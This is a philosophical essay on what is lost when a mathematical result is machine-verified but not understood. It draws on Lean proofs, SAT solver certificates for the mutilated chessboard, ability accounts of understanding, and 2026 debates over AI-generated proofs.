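# What is lost when a result is verified but not understood

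## Verifying a result and understanding it

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, while understanding it means grasping why it is correct or, if it is a design or a plan, why it works. People usually do both at once. A mathematician who reads a colleague's proof, for example, is convinced of the theorem and also gets some idea of why it is true. But computers have made it common to verify a result without understanding it. One program writes a proof far too long for anyone to read, and a second program confirms that every step is sound. People then have excellent grounds for believing the theorem but no idea why it is true.

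People disagree about whether anything of practical value is missing when a result is verified but not understood. Some argue that users who do not understand a result can rely on it but cannot extend it or modify it safely, and will not notice when they use it where it does not apply. Others think users need only the guarantee of correctness. Still others agree that understanding is useful but expect that people can acquire it later, or that machines can understand the result for them.

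A *verified result* is one that somebody has shown to be correct by a check that does not require the checker to know why the result holds. The *certificate* is the object or record that the checker accepts. A result is *opaque* when it is available and trusted but nobody who uses it can say why it holds or works. Opacity can be temporary, since a theorem that is opaque to everybody now may be a classroom exercise in twenty years. *Faithfulness* is the match between a formal statement or specification and what people meant by it. *Understanding* is harder to define, and philosophers have several accounts of it. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues for treating it as a matter of abilities, meaning what someone can do when reasoning about the mathematics.

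### Three grades of certificate

The strongest certificate is a machine-checked proof. The best-known tool for making one is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument as code. Automation can fill in steps, and AI systems can write entire proofs. Lean turns the argument, whatever its source, into a fully explicit object and passes it to a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel checks that each step applies one of a few fixed rules to axioms, definitions or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A bug elsewhere in Lean may produce a broken proof, but the kernel will reject it, so people mainly have to trust this small program and the axioms.

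The kernel does not check whether a definition matches its intended meaning, so if somebody has written one wrongly, it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It also does not check whether a theorem is interesting. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest. A proof can also pass the kernel even if no person could follow the argument.

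In a proof by exhaustive computation, people first reduce a theorem to a finite number of cases, and a program then checks them all. Avigad's examples include the four-colour theorem (any flat map needs at most four colours if neighbouring countries are to differ), which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, and the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres, for which Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. Such proofs are less secure because they depend on the program being correct. Bryant and Heule (2021), in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver*, explain this difficulty for *SAT solvers*, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. If a solver finds such values, anyone can plug them in and check, but if it reports that none exist, the user has to trust complicated software that may have missed a solution.

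Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) recall in *Apply All, Prove Once* that early developers found bugs in their solvers well after deployment, because an answer of "no" with no supporting evidence had hidden them. Developers then made solvers log their reasoning so that a separate checker could go over it. Some of these checkers are simple enough that people have formally proved them correct, and the annual SAT competition has required such logs in its main track since 2016. An exhaustive search with a checked log amounts to a machine-checked proof, but it can run to terabytes, which nobody will read.

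The weakest certificate, and surely the most common, is a record of tests passed over a limited range. Such a record can mislead, as it could in the problem of colouring the squares of an n×n board with n colours so that no queen can move between two squares of the same colour. Bryant and colleagues report that this is impossible for n = 8, 9 and 10, but mathematicians have found colourings for every n from 11 to 26. Someone who had tested only the three smaller boards might well have concluded that larger boards never work either. Mathematicians conjecture that every board beyond n = 26 also has a colouring, but the sixteen successes so far do not prove it.

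Designs and plans nearly always have this last kind of certificate. A bridge design has passed its load cases, a program has passed its test suite, and a plan may have been tested in a simulation. An engineer could in principle do better by writing a formal model of the bridge and proving things about the model, as people do for some software, but the proofs would apply to the real bridge only if the model's assumptions were accurate, such as those about the wind. So when a poorly understood program fails in a new setting, the cause is not obvious. It may have failed because nobody understood it, or because the tests never covered that setting, in which case a stronger certificate would have been enough without any better understanding. Any comparison between mathematics and engineering has to distinguish these two explanations.

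### The chessboard with two missing corners

The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle in 1946. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. If each domino covers two adjacent squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining board?

Failed attempts to cover the board by hand are only weak evidence that it can't be done, but a SAT solver can prove it. Heule, Kiesl and Biere describe the usual encoding in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*. Each possible domino position becomes a variable, which is true if a domino lies there. For each square, one *clause* (a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold) requires some domino to cover it, and further clauses forbid any two dominoes from covering it together. The 8×8 board needs 108 variables and 344 clauses.

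The solver then derives new clauses, typically by a rule called *resolution*, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". For example, if the missing corners are a1 and h8, the corner a8 still has to be covered, so one clause requires a domino on a8–b8 or a domino on a8–a7. Another clause forbids dominoes on both a8–b8 and b8–c8, because b8 cannot lie under both. Resolution combines these into a new clause, which says that either a domino lies on a8–a7 or none lies on b8–c8. The solver continues until it derives the empty clause, which cannot be true because it contains no alternatives. The original requirements therefore contradict one another. The list of derived clauses is the certificate. Once a checker has confirmed that each clause follows from earlier ones, nobody can reasonably doubt that 31 dominoes cannot cover the board.

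Faithfulness matters even here. Suppose that whoever typed in the puzzle forgot to remove the second corner. The board would then have 63 squares, an odd number, so dominoes could not cover it. The solver would again report that no covering exists, and the checker would accept the certificate. The answer to the original puzzle would be right only by luck, because the certificate would be for a different puzzle.

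The colours of the squares show why 31 dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A chessboard has 32 squares of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour. If the missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black squares remain. Each domino covers one white square and one black, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 white squares, but the board has only 30.

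The solver's clauses contain nothing about colour. Heule and colleagues point out that an automated reasoner would have to come up with the colours itself, and proofs without them can be very long. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard case for theorem-proving programs. Dantchev and Riis later proved him right in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*, showing that any resolution proof for a 2n×2n board has size $2^{\Omega(n)}$, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive c once n is large.

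Dantchev and Riis turn a proof into a game. A Prover asks, one at a time, whether a domino lies in a given place, and may forget old answers to save memory. An Adversary answers as though a covering existed and delays the contradiction for as long as possible. A short resolution proof would give the Prover a winning strategy with few different memory states. But they show that the Prover must at some point remember a number of answers proportional to n. They also show that if the Adversary chooses at random how to fill in each region of the board, any particular set of that many answers turns up with exponentially small probability, so a short list of memory states cannot cover every game.

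The theorem describes how proof length grows with board size and doesn't give a length for the ordinary board. In practice, the growth causes difficulty even on fairly small boards. The 2018 SAT competition included boards from 15×15 to 20×20, and no solver solved the two largest within 5,000 seconds. For the 20×20 board, Bryant and colleagues report that Kissat, a leading solver, produces a certificate of more than 65 million clauses. The colouring argument for that board uses the same few sentences as before, with different numbers.

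The lower bound applies only to resolution. Machine proofs of this fact can be short if they are allowed to introduce new variables as abbreviations. Bryant and colleagues construct short proofs that add up the dominoes crossing from each column to the next, with weights of 1 and 2 that alternate exactly as the colours do, and keep only the remainder on division by 3. This is the colour count expressed as arithmetic, and people supplied it. With it, the certificate reaches a million clauses only at n = 140, or at n = 384 if the proof establishes repeated steps once, as lemmas.

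Heule and colleagues found another short argument by studying proofs that a modified solver had produced. Wherever two horizontal dominoes lie one directly below the other, two vertical dominoes would cover the same four squares, so a search can safely ignore the horizontal arrangement. Excluding that pattern and a similar one makes the remaining problem easy for an ordinary solver. People can therefore get ideas from a certificate by studying it. Machine-checking also doesn't make a result opaque, since proof assistants such as Isabelle can check the colouring argument itself, and the certificate is then also the reason the result is true.

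### What the colouring lets a person do

A person who has only the solver's certificate for the 8×8 board and a person who has followed the colouring argument both know that the covering is impossible. Only the second can generalize the result, adapt it, spot similar errors, and tell where it stops applying.

The argument generalizes with almost no extra work. It depends only on the missing squares sharing a colour, not on their being corners, so it covers all 992 ways to remove two squares of one colour from the 8×8 board, and the same removals on every larger board with sides of even length. Similar reasoning applies to a knight, which changes colour with every move. It cannot start in one corner, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner, because opposite corners share a colour and 63 moves would leave it on the other one. The solver's certificate covers only one board,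 and every other case needs a new run.

How far someone can generalize depends on which reason they have, though. Shmuel Winograd proved the same result by counting odd and even numbers. The top row has seven squares, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must reach down from it into the second row. The same holds between the second row and the third, and so on for all seven pairs of neighbouring rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same reasoning applied to columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The two totals must add up to an even number, but the board needs 31 dominoes. This proof is correct and easy to follow, and with a little care it also extends to the removal of any two squares of one colour. But removing four white squares from the full board leaves 28 white squares and 32 black ones, so no covering exists. Winograd's argument doesn't prove this,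 because its totals are consistent with the 30 dominoes that the board would need.

To adapt the argument, a person has to know which property it depends on. One variation is to try to cover the 8×8 board, with one square missing, using 21 straight 1×3 tiles instead of dominoes. Black and white no longer help, since a tile covers two squares of one colour and one of the other. The old colouring worked because every domino covered one square of each colour, as the course notes *MATH 348 lecture 41* explain. Three colours in diagonal stripes restore that property. Futility Closet's *block diagram* (2025) gives the counts as 22, 21 and 21. Removing the bottom left corner leaves 22, 21 and 20, but 21 tiles need 21 of each, so no covering exists. Mirror images of the colouring rule out the other corners. The missing square must have the colour with 22 squares in every reflection of the colouring,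 and only c3, c6, f3 and f6 do. Coverings for those four are easy to find, according to Cut the Knot's *Straight Tromino on a Chessboard*. The lecture notes use four colours in the same way to show that 1×4 tiles cannot cover a 10×10 board, since the counts are 24, 25, 25 and 26 and a covering would need 25 of each.

Suppose next that a student hands in a drawing that claims to show dominoes covering a 6×6 board without two opposite corners. That board has 34 squares, 16 of one colour and 18 of the other, so someone who knows the colouring argument can reject the drawing without looking at it. Someone who has only the 8×8 certificate can check the drawing domino by domino and will find an overlap or a gap. But this doesn't tell them that no such drawing can work, so they would have to check any corrected version too.

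Knowing where the argument stops applying is the subtlest of the four abilities. Unequal colour counts rule out a covering, but equal counts do not guarantee one. Suppose a full board loses both neighbours of a corner square, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour, but keeps the corner itself. The board now has 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. If exactly one square of each colour is missing, a covering always exists. This is Gomory's theorem, named after the mathematician Ralph Gomory, whose proof appeared in 1973. The proof needs a separate idea, a closed path that steps from neighbour to neighbour and visits every square once, so that the colours alternate along it. Removing one white and one black square cuts the path into two stretches, each with an even number of squares (one stretch may be empty), and dominoes laid end to end along both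 stretches cover the board. Someone who had only memorized "count the colours" would have no warning that the test is exact for two missing squares but not for four.

The person with the certificate can still find out whether dominoes can cover other boards. Fast general methods can decide this for any board, and he could run one on the 6×6 board or on the board with the stranded corner and get the right answer each time. But he would have to think of asking, and each answer would apply to only one board. The disagreement over opaque results is mostly about whether that is a serious handicap or a minor inconvenience, and a puzzle this small cannot settle it.

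### Checking every step

Mathematicians distinguished checking a proof from understanding it long before they had computers. In 1908, Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof consists in examining each step in turn and finding it correct. He allowed that for some people it does, but said that most also want to know of the steps "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another", and do not think they have understood the proof until they know this. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, wrote more bluntly in 1950 that every mathematician knows that a reader who has only verified the deductions step by step has not really understood the proof, and still lacks insight into the ideas that led to this chain of deductions rather than any other. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris start from both remarks in their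 own account of understanding a proof. Avigad observes that mathematicians quite often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it.

Poincaré and Bourbaki had human readers in mind, and a human who checks a proof attentively will usually learn something of the idea behind it. A checking program gains no such understanding, and the people who rely on it need not have read any of the proof. If we ask Poincaré's question about the 65 million clauses for the 20×20 board, why this step was taken rather than another, the best answer is probably that the solver's search happened to go that way.

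## The argument from abilities

A person who has only the solver's certificate for the 20×20 board knows that dominoes cannot cover it but not why. Most people would say that this person does not understand the result. Some philosophers hold that understanding something consists of being able to do certain things with it, such as explaining it and applying it to new cases, a view called the *ability account*. If they are right, anyone who doesn't understand a result also lacks some abilities, and engineers, programmers and mathematicians may need those abilities in their work. The ability account offers the most direct reason to think that an opaque result is worth less than one that people understand.

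Four abilities came with the colouring argument: generalizing a result, adapting it, spotting similar errors and knowing where it stops applying. No philosopher's list of abilities matches these four exactly.

### What the philosophers require

Alison Hills gives an unusually exact list in her 2016 essay "Understanding Why". Take some fact p and the reason for it, q. On her view, a person who understands why p can do six things:

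- follow somebody else's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
- conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true, where p′ and q′ resemble p and q but are not the same
- give q as the explanation of p
- give q′ as the explanation of p′

Hills describes a person with these abilities as having *cognitive control* over the relation between the fact and its reason. In *Understanding*, Sullivan (2017) quotes Hills's example of a cat called Tibbles. Someone can learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and even that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to draw such connections without help. On hearing that Rex is a dog, that person may have no view on whether Rex is a mammal. He or she lacks the abilities that involve p′ and q′, which are the closest to generalizing and adapting.

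Sven Delarivière and Bart Van Kerkhove defend a looser version. They hold that understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it in a given context, and they doubt that any fixed list of abilities would suit every subject. Much of their case is against the alternatives. A feeling of understanding is a poor guide because people often have it and are wrong. An inner mental picture is not much better, since nobody can inspect another person's. If somebody who was plainly excellent at geometry turned out to have a strange picture, we would change our minds about which pictures are right rather than conclude that she didn't understand geometry. In practice we judge people by what they do over a range of circumstances. Memorized answers therefore don't count, because a person who has only memorized them fails when the question changes.

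They also allow that someone can understand mathematics without being able to explain what she does. A mathematician who reliably extends other people's proofs but is very bad at explaining how she does it has, on their view, a good deal of understanding, though less than if she could explain it too. Hills puts explaining near the centre of understanding, so she would presumably credit this mathematician with less of it.

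Avigad wants a description of the abilities that make up understanding that would apply equally to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians. In 2008 he drew up a list for proofs. Someone who understands a proof can, among other things, outline it, fill in details when a sceptic asks, recast it in different terms, say where it uses each hypothesis and what goes wrong without it, and suggest generalizations. Of the four abilities, only spotting similar errors has no clear counterpart on the list.

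One of his more recent examples compares two proofs of the same theorem. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4². School algebra is enough to prove this, because

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

and anyone can check it by multiplying out both sides. Avigad thinks that this proof leaves the result mysterious. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The *norm* of such a number is a + bi multiplied by a − bi, which comes to a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows in one line.

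Someone who knows the proof with norms has a good idea of what to try next. If she replaces i with a square root of −2, the norm becomes a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form must also have that form. She would doubt that the pattern holds for sums of three squares, because she has no number system to go with them. It does fail there, since 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²) but 15 is not. The algebraic identity is just as certain as the proof with norms and produces new examples on demand, but it gives much less of a hint about which other patterns will work.

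Hamami and Morris, who write specifically about proofs, describe understanding as the outcome of a process in which the reader rationally reconstructs the proof's plan. They take the idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom a plan is a network of intentions that a person makes more specific as the work proceeds. The plan of a proof is a tree. Its root is the intention to prove the theorem, which branches into smaller intentions until each branch ends in a single inference. In the colouring argument for the chessboard, for example, the intention to show that no covering exists branches into showing that every domino takes one square of each colour and showing that the board has more squares of one colour than of the other. The reader has to recover the shape of the tree and also work out for herself why someone would divide each intention in that way. This reasoning would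 answer Poincaré's question about the order of the steps.

Hamami and Morris's account has the odd consequence that a person can understand most of the plan of a proof by exhaustive computation and still not understand why the theorem is true. The plan can be very easy to reconstruct, at least in outline, because anybody can see why checking every case would work without knowing why every case comes out the right way. Hamami and Morris do treat understanding a proof and understanding why its theorem holds as separate achievements, and say that the first is most often a precondition for the second.

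### The argument step by step

The full argument goes like this:

1. A person who has only a certificate for a result does not understand why the result holds.
2. Understanding why a result holds consists in having certain abilities, including the four.
3. So this person does not have the four abilities through understanding.
4. The person has no other way to get them.
5. The four abilities are worth having in practice.
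6. So the person lacks something of practical value.

People who make the argument informally tend to infer the practical loss directly from the lack of understanding, and leave out the claim that is hardest to defend, which is that understanding is the only way to get the abilities.

### How much does the holder of a certificate understand?

Philosophers often discuss a child whose house has burned down. In Sullivan's version, a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and started the fire. A fire marshal explains this to the father, who knows roughly how batteries work and can see that tape over the terminals would have prevented the fire. The father tells his daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She now knows the cause, but most philosophers deny that she understands why the house burned down, because she can't explain how batteries could start a fire or say what would have made a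 difference.

A person who has only a certificate is worse off than the daughter, who can at least name the batteries. He has only the conclusion and an assurance that it follows from the axioms. Some philosophers think that understanding why something happened is just knowing the explanation, but even they should agree that he doesn't understand, since he doesn't know the explanation. The opening premise is therefore very safe for a philosophical claim.

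Few people, however, have only a certificate. Most users know something about the subject, and some know part of the proof. Understanding also seems to come in degrees. Paulina Sliwa, for example, holds that the daughter understands why the house burned down, but only to a very limited extent. An ability account easily allows for degrees, because a person can have more or fewer of the abilities and exercise them over a wider or narrower range of cases. Hamami and Morris's account also allows for them, since a reader may have reconstructed only some branches of the tree.

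The abilities a person gains from partly understanding a proof depend on which part she understands. Someone who has followed how Appel and Haken reduced the four-colour theorem to a finite list of cases knows that the reduction relies on the map being flat, so she will not expect four colours to be enough on the surface of a doughnut, where some maps need seven. But if she alters the problem in a way that changes the list of cases, she cannot predict the results for the new cases until a computer has checked them.

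A user who knows nothing of the proof still has the theorem's statement, and a precise statement includes conditions under which the theorem holds. The user can safely apply the theorem wherever those conditions are met, but can't tell whether it also holds in cases just outside them. The premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about what the certificate contributes. Until somebody studies it, a certificate adds almost nothing to its user's understanding.

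### Is understanding the same thing as these abilities?

If understanding a result just means having certain abilities, then "no understanding, so no abilities" is true by definition and doesn't show what is lost when a result is opaque. To find out whether a user understands a result in this sense, we would have to find out whether he can generalize it, adapt it and so on, which is what we wanted to know.

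The definition doesn't even show that he lacks all four abilities. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove require enough of the appropriate abilities for understanding, and a person who doesn't have enough may still have some. A programmer might be unable to explain or extend an algorithm, but have watched it fail so often that she is very good at predicting which inputs will break it. By their definition she may well not understand the algorithm, but she knows where it stops working. So each of the four abilities needs its own evidence.

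An ability theorist could avoid the triviality by saying that understanding is something separate that gives people the abilities. Hills prefers the view that the abilities make up understanding, but she leaves open the possibility that understanding is the ground of the abilities. If it is the ground, "no understanding, so no abilities" becomes a claim about the world that could be false, because something else might give people the same abilities.

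Sullivan has a different objection. She agrees that abilities are part of understanding, but argues that philosophers have confused two kinds. Centring clay on a potter's wheel is a practical ability, and having it is know-how. Seeing that a traffic light is red also takes an ability, since the person needs working eyesight and would have to get the colour right in similar situations. But this is an ability to form true beliefs, and nobody thinks that knowing the colour of a traffic light is know-how. On her view, understanding involves abilities of this second, cognitive kind. In the father's case, the relevant ability is the one that let him grasp how the batteries led to the fire. She concludes that understanding is not know-how.

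She is mainly addressing a debate about whether understanding is more than knowledge of facts. But the objection also matters for opaque results, because modifying a program or redesigning a bridge looks more like making a vase than like seeing a traffic light. If understanding is only forming a grasp, a person could understand a result very well and still be bad at adapting it. This surely happens, since many people who immediately follow the two-colour argument for dominoes would never think of using three colours for 1×3 tiles.

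An ability theorist could reply that most of the four abilities are cognitive by Sullivan's own standard. Recognizing an error, seeing how far a result extends and seeing where it stops are all matters of forming true beliefs. Adapting a design is more practical, but much of the difficulty is working out what to change.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove would probably question the idea of a grasp that lies behind what people do. If the father could answer no questions about batteries and fires, we would have no reason to think he had grasped anything. That seems right as a point about evidence, but it doesn't follow that the grasp consists only of the answers, just as a fever isn't a thermometer reading even though doctors use thermometers to detect fevers.

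A more promising reply distinguishes using an ability from acquiring one. A driver uses her eyesight to learn that the light is red, but she gains no new ability. To understand why the house burned down, the father has to gain new abilities, such as the ability to prevent the next fire. Checking a certificate is like looking at the traffic light. The user gains a true belief by using his ability to run a trustworthy checker, but afterwards he can do little that he couldn't do before, apart from relying on the result.

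The ability theorist could also concede the point and talk about knowledge instead. Amber Riaz, whom Sullivan quotes, describes full understanding as a kind of "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why p, why p′, and why the differences between the two cases matter. On this view the holder of a certificate lacks a large body of knowledge, and the argument works much as before, but the remedy changes. People can often pass on knowledge easily, so attaching a note that explains the colouring argument to the chessboard certificate might be enough. If the user lacks a skill, they will need practice as well.

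### Other ways to get the same abilities

None of these replies shows that only someone who understands a result can do what understanding makes possible. That claim is empirical and, as it stands, too strong. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, uses a small example to show why. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one verifies that they come to 5,050. One can also write the sequence forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so twice the total is 10,100. Park thinks that understanding begins with this pairing.

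The pairing extends easily to the numbers from 1 to n, giving a sum of n(n + 1)/2, and to any other evenly spaced list. It is also easy to see where the method fails, such as with squares. The pairs no longer have equal sums, since 1² + 100² is 10,001 but 2² + 99² is 9,805.

But a person with a computer can add up any list of reasonable length in less time than it takes to think of the pairing, so he has lost very little without it. He can add up the squares just as easily. However, adding cannot give him a formula for every n. He might guess one from the first few totals and ask a machine to prove it, but he still would not understand the general result.

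A user who does not understand a result can run a tool again on each new case, experiment, ask somebody who does understand, look for a different proof of the same theorem, or hand the whole task to a machine. Given enough time and money, one of these will often work. The argument therefore depends on the comparative claim that a person who does not understand a result cannot get the same abilities as quickly, cheaply or reliably as one who does.

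Whether this is true depends on how many new cases come up, how much work each one takes to check, and whether the user notices that a case is new. A user who doesn't suspect that anything has changed won't run the tool again. A fair comparison would give both people the same tools, because a mathematician who understands the colouring argument can also run a solver.

### Restatements in 2026

Several writers returned to the argument in 2026, as AI systems began to produce proofs in large numbers. Park gives a cautious version, in which a certificate by itself need not make a proof's central ideas intelligible. His main example is OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to OpenAI, the proof shows that a fluid under a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. The company also released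 a version in Lean. Park argues that people could have every reason to trust such a certificate and still have no illuminating account of how the singularity arises.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go much further. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. They now criticize OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 mathematical manuscripts, of which 162 had proofs that Lean had checked. They have doubts about the definitions in such proofs and about the checking software, but they argue that even if an unreadable machine-verified proof were entirely correct, it would transmit only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They think a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques to different problems. They put the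 utility of a manuscript at "effectively zero" if a graduate student can get no new way of thinking out of it.

The checker does output only a single bit, but that bit can still be useful. Someone waiting for the result of a medical test is also waiting for one bit. Its value depends on the question, and a user who needs the answer to an important question can rely on the theorem without reading the proof. DeMillo and Lipton partly answer this by noting that interesting results which assume a conjecture remain valid whether or not the conjecture is true. That may be enough for a mathematician exploring the subject, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to act on the conclusion.

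The proof also contains more information than the fact that the result was verified. A Lean proof records which definitions and earlier results it uses. A user can delete one of the theorem's hypotheses and run the checker again. If the kernel still accepts the proof, the user has generalized the theorem without understanding it. This kind of generalization is modest, since it works only when the proof never needed the hypothesis, but it takes more than knowing that the theorem was verified. People can also study a certificate and learn from it, as Heule and colleagues did with the solver's proofs about the chessboard.

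Some machine-made proofs are readable. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), an amateur mathematician named Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a Paul Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The model produced a correct proof of less than a page, using an approach that people had not tried. The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman thought it belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. The single-bit argument does not apply to a proof like that. Somebody would have to try to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to find out how many of them it does apply to.

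Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, makes a related argument about Lean proofs in *The fall of the theorem economy*. A correct but unintelligible proof, he says, is not "accretive", meaning it does not add to the body of mathematics that later work can build on. His example is a Lean proof by the startup Math Inc of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It runs to 200,000 lines and, by his account, offers no clean set of definitions and lemmas for other proofs to use, so it sits outside Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Kontorovich calls the missing work *canonization*, which means rewriting a one-off formal proof so that it is general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the library.

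This example is slightly awkward for the argument from abilities, because mathematicians do understand Viazovska's theorems. She and her collaborators published proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. But nobody can easily reuse the Lean code, and understanding the theorems did not make it any better organized. Bessis could fairly answer that only somebody who understands the mathematics could reorganize the code well. In that case, understanding is necessary for reuse but not sufficient, because reuse also depends on how the code is organized.

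A better example comes from his own career. He says that in one of his old preprints the main theorem was easy to prove, and the real innovation was the language, especially two definitions. He later used one of the definitions to settle a long-standing conjecture about reflection groups, and other mathematicians adopted the language in a 700-page book. A certificate for the theorem alone would have given mathematicians none of this. This is only one mathematician's account of his own work, but it fits a complaint he quotes from Daniel Litt, who looked at AI systems' answers to ten research questions that a group of mathematicians released in February 2026. Litt thought that the systems' combined attempts had probably solved between six and eight of the questions. But he found that the main ideas were often completely unclear, and that the models usually just kept going where human authors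 would have introduced useful new objects and terms.

François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, which is using AI to speed up mathematics research, is more hopeful. He told Physics World that software can translate a Lean proof back into a sketch, a series of lemmas or ordinary language that a mathematician can work with. If this works well, many opaque proofs will not stay opaque for long. But the translation would have to recover the plan of the proof as well as its steps, because Poincaré's readers could already read every step and still missed the plan.

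Bessis himself sees some value in opaque proofs. He expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib and a second library, which he calls "Mathslop", of results known to be correct through proofs nobody has ever understood. He also expects machines to eventually canonize proofs better than people do, although in spring 2026 he rated their ability to do so as barely above zero. He makes an exception for applied mathematics, but not for the Riemann hypothesis. He says it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if this brought forward fusion power, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two.

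## The argument from reliability

In Bessis's fusion example, the engineers who build the reactor need the solution to be right, but they don't need to know why. Defenders of opaque results think most uses of knowledge are like this. They argue that people act on a result because it is true, and that a good certificate establishes its truth at least as well as a human reader could, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

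*Black-box use* means relying on a result's truth or output without using anything about why it holds. People did this long before computers. A carpenter who wants a square corner measures 3 feet along one side and 4 feet along the other, then adjusts the angle until the diagonal is 5 feet. He may not know how to prove that a triangle with those sides has a right angle. He lacks all four abilities with respect to that theorem, but his corners are still square. Someone making the argument from reliability can therefore accept that opacity deprives people of abilities while denying that most users need them.

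### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had this argument over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof lists well over a thousand arrangements of countries. Every map must contain at least one of them, but none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists. A computer checked the list, and nobody could repeat the check by hand.

The British mathematician Frank Bonsall called "our own personal understanding" the essential element of a proof, and complained that people cannot achieve it if part of the argument is hidden in a box. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) quote him in *The Mark of Understanding* as an example of how strongly mathematicians want to understand their results. His complaint is about the purpose of a proof, and gives no reason to doubt the theorem or avoid using it.

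The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different problem in 1979. He thought mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, meaning go through all of it themselves, and nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. He imagined a Martian community whose mathematicians come to trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, even when he tells them his argument is too long for them to follow. We would not call that a proof, and Tymoczko argued that appealing to a computer has the same form, except that we have good evidence that computers are reliable. But this is evidence about machines, like the evidence a physicist might have about a telescope. He concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment, so mathematicians would have to change their idea of what a proof is.

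Tyler Burge replied in a 1998 essay, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". A mathematician who reaches the last line of a long proof has to rely on her memory of having established the first. Burge thinks that memory merely preserves the grounds she already had. If relying on it added a premise such as "my memory is usually accurate", every long proof would rest on evidence about human brains, and hardly any mathematics would be independent of experience. He extends this to what other people tell us. Unless there are reasons for doubt, a person is entitled to accept something intelligible that someone presents as true, without evidence that the speaker is reliable. He argues that computers can pass on mathematical knowledge in much the same way. On his view, we use our eyes to read the screen, but what we see is not part of the justification for the theorem.

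Philosophers still disagree about whether a machine's output deserves the same default trust as a person's word. But the answer hardly matters to someone who wants to use the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko and Burge agree that people know the theorem, and neither says this knowledge requires anyone to understand why four colours are enough.

Much of science already depends on this kind of knowledge. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or defended every part of it. He argued that either nobody knows what the paper reports or a person can know something without having the evidence for it. He thought the second conclusion was obviously better, and added that someone who insists on working everything out alone will often end up with worse beliefs than someone who defers to the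 right expert. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out that mathematicians also accept peer-reviewed results that only a few referees have read, so the referees function as trustworthy black boxes.

Unlike a certificate, however, a referee usually understands at least some of what she approves. Hardwig's non-expert has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, but no expert understands why an opaque result holds. A defender of certificates can answer that it was rational to trust the referee because she is usually right, and a proof checker is right more often. I think this answer works if the user only wants to know whether to believe the theorem, but not if they also want to ask follow-up questions about it.

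Mathematicians soon used the four-colour theorem to prove other results. In 1943 Hugo Hadwiger made a conjecture about colouring graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines, so that joined dots have different colours. He conjectured that any graph that needs t colours can be reduced to t dots, all joined to one another, by deleting dots or lines and by shrinking lines until the dots at their ends merge. In 1993 Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas proved this for six colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have a dot whose removal leaves a graph that can be drawn on a flat surface with no lines crossing. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough for that graph, and a fifth will do for the missing dot, so the original graph doesn't need six. The difficulty lies in proving that such a dot exists. The rest of the proof uses only the fact that the four-colour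 theorem is true, so it would be the same if the theorem had a one-page explanation.

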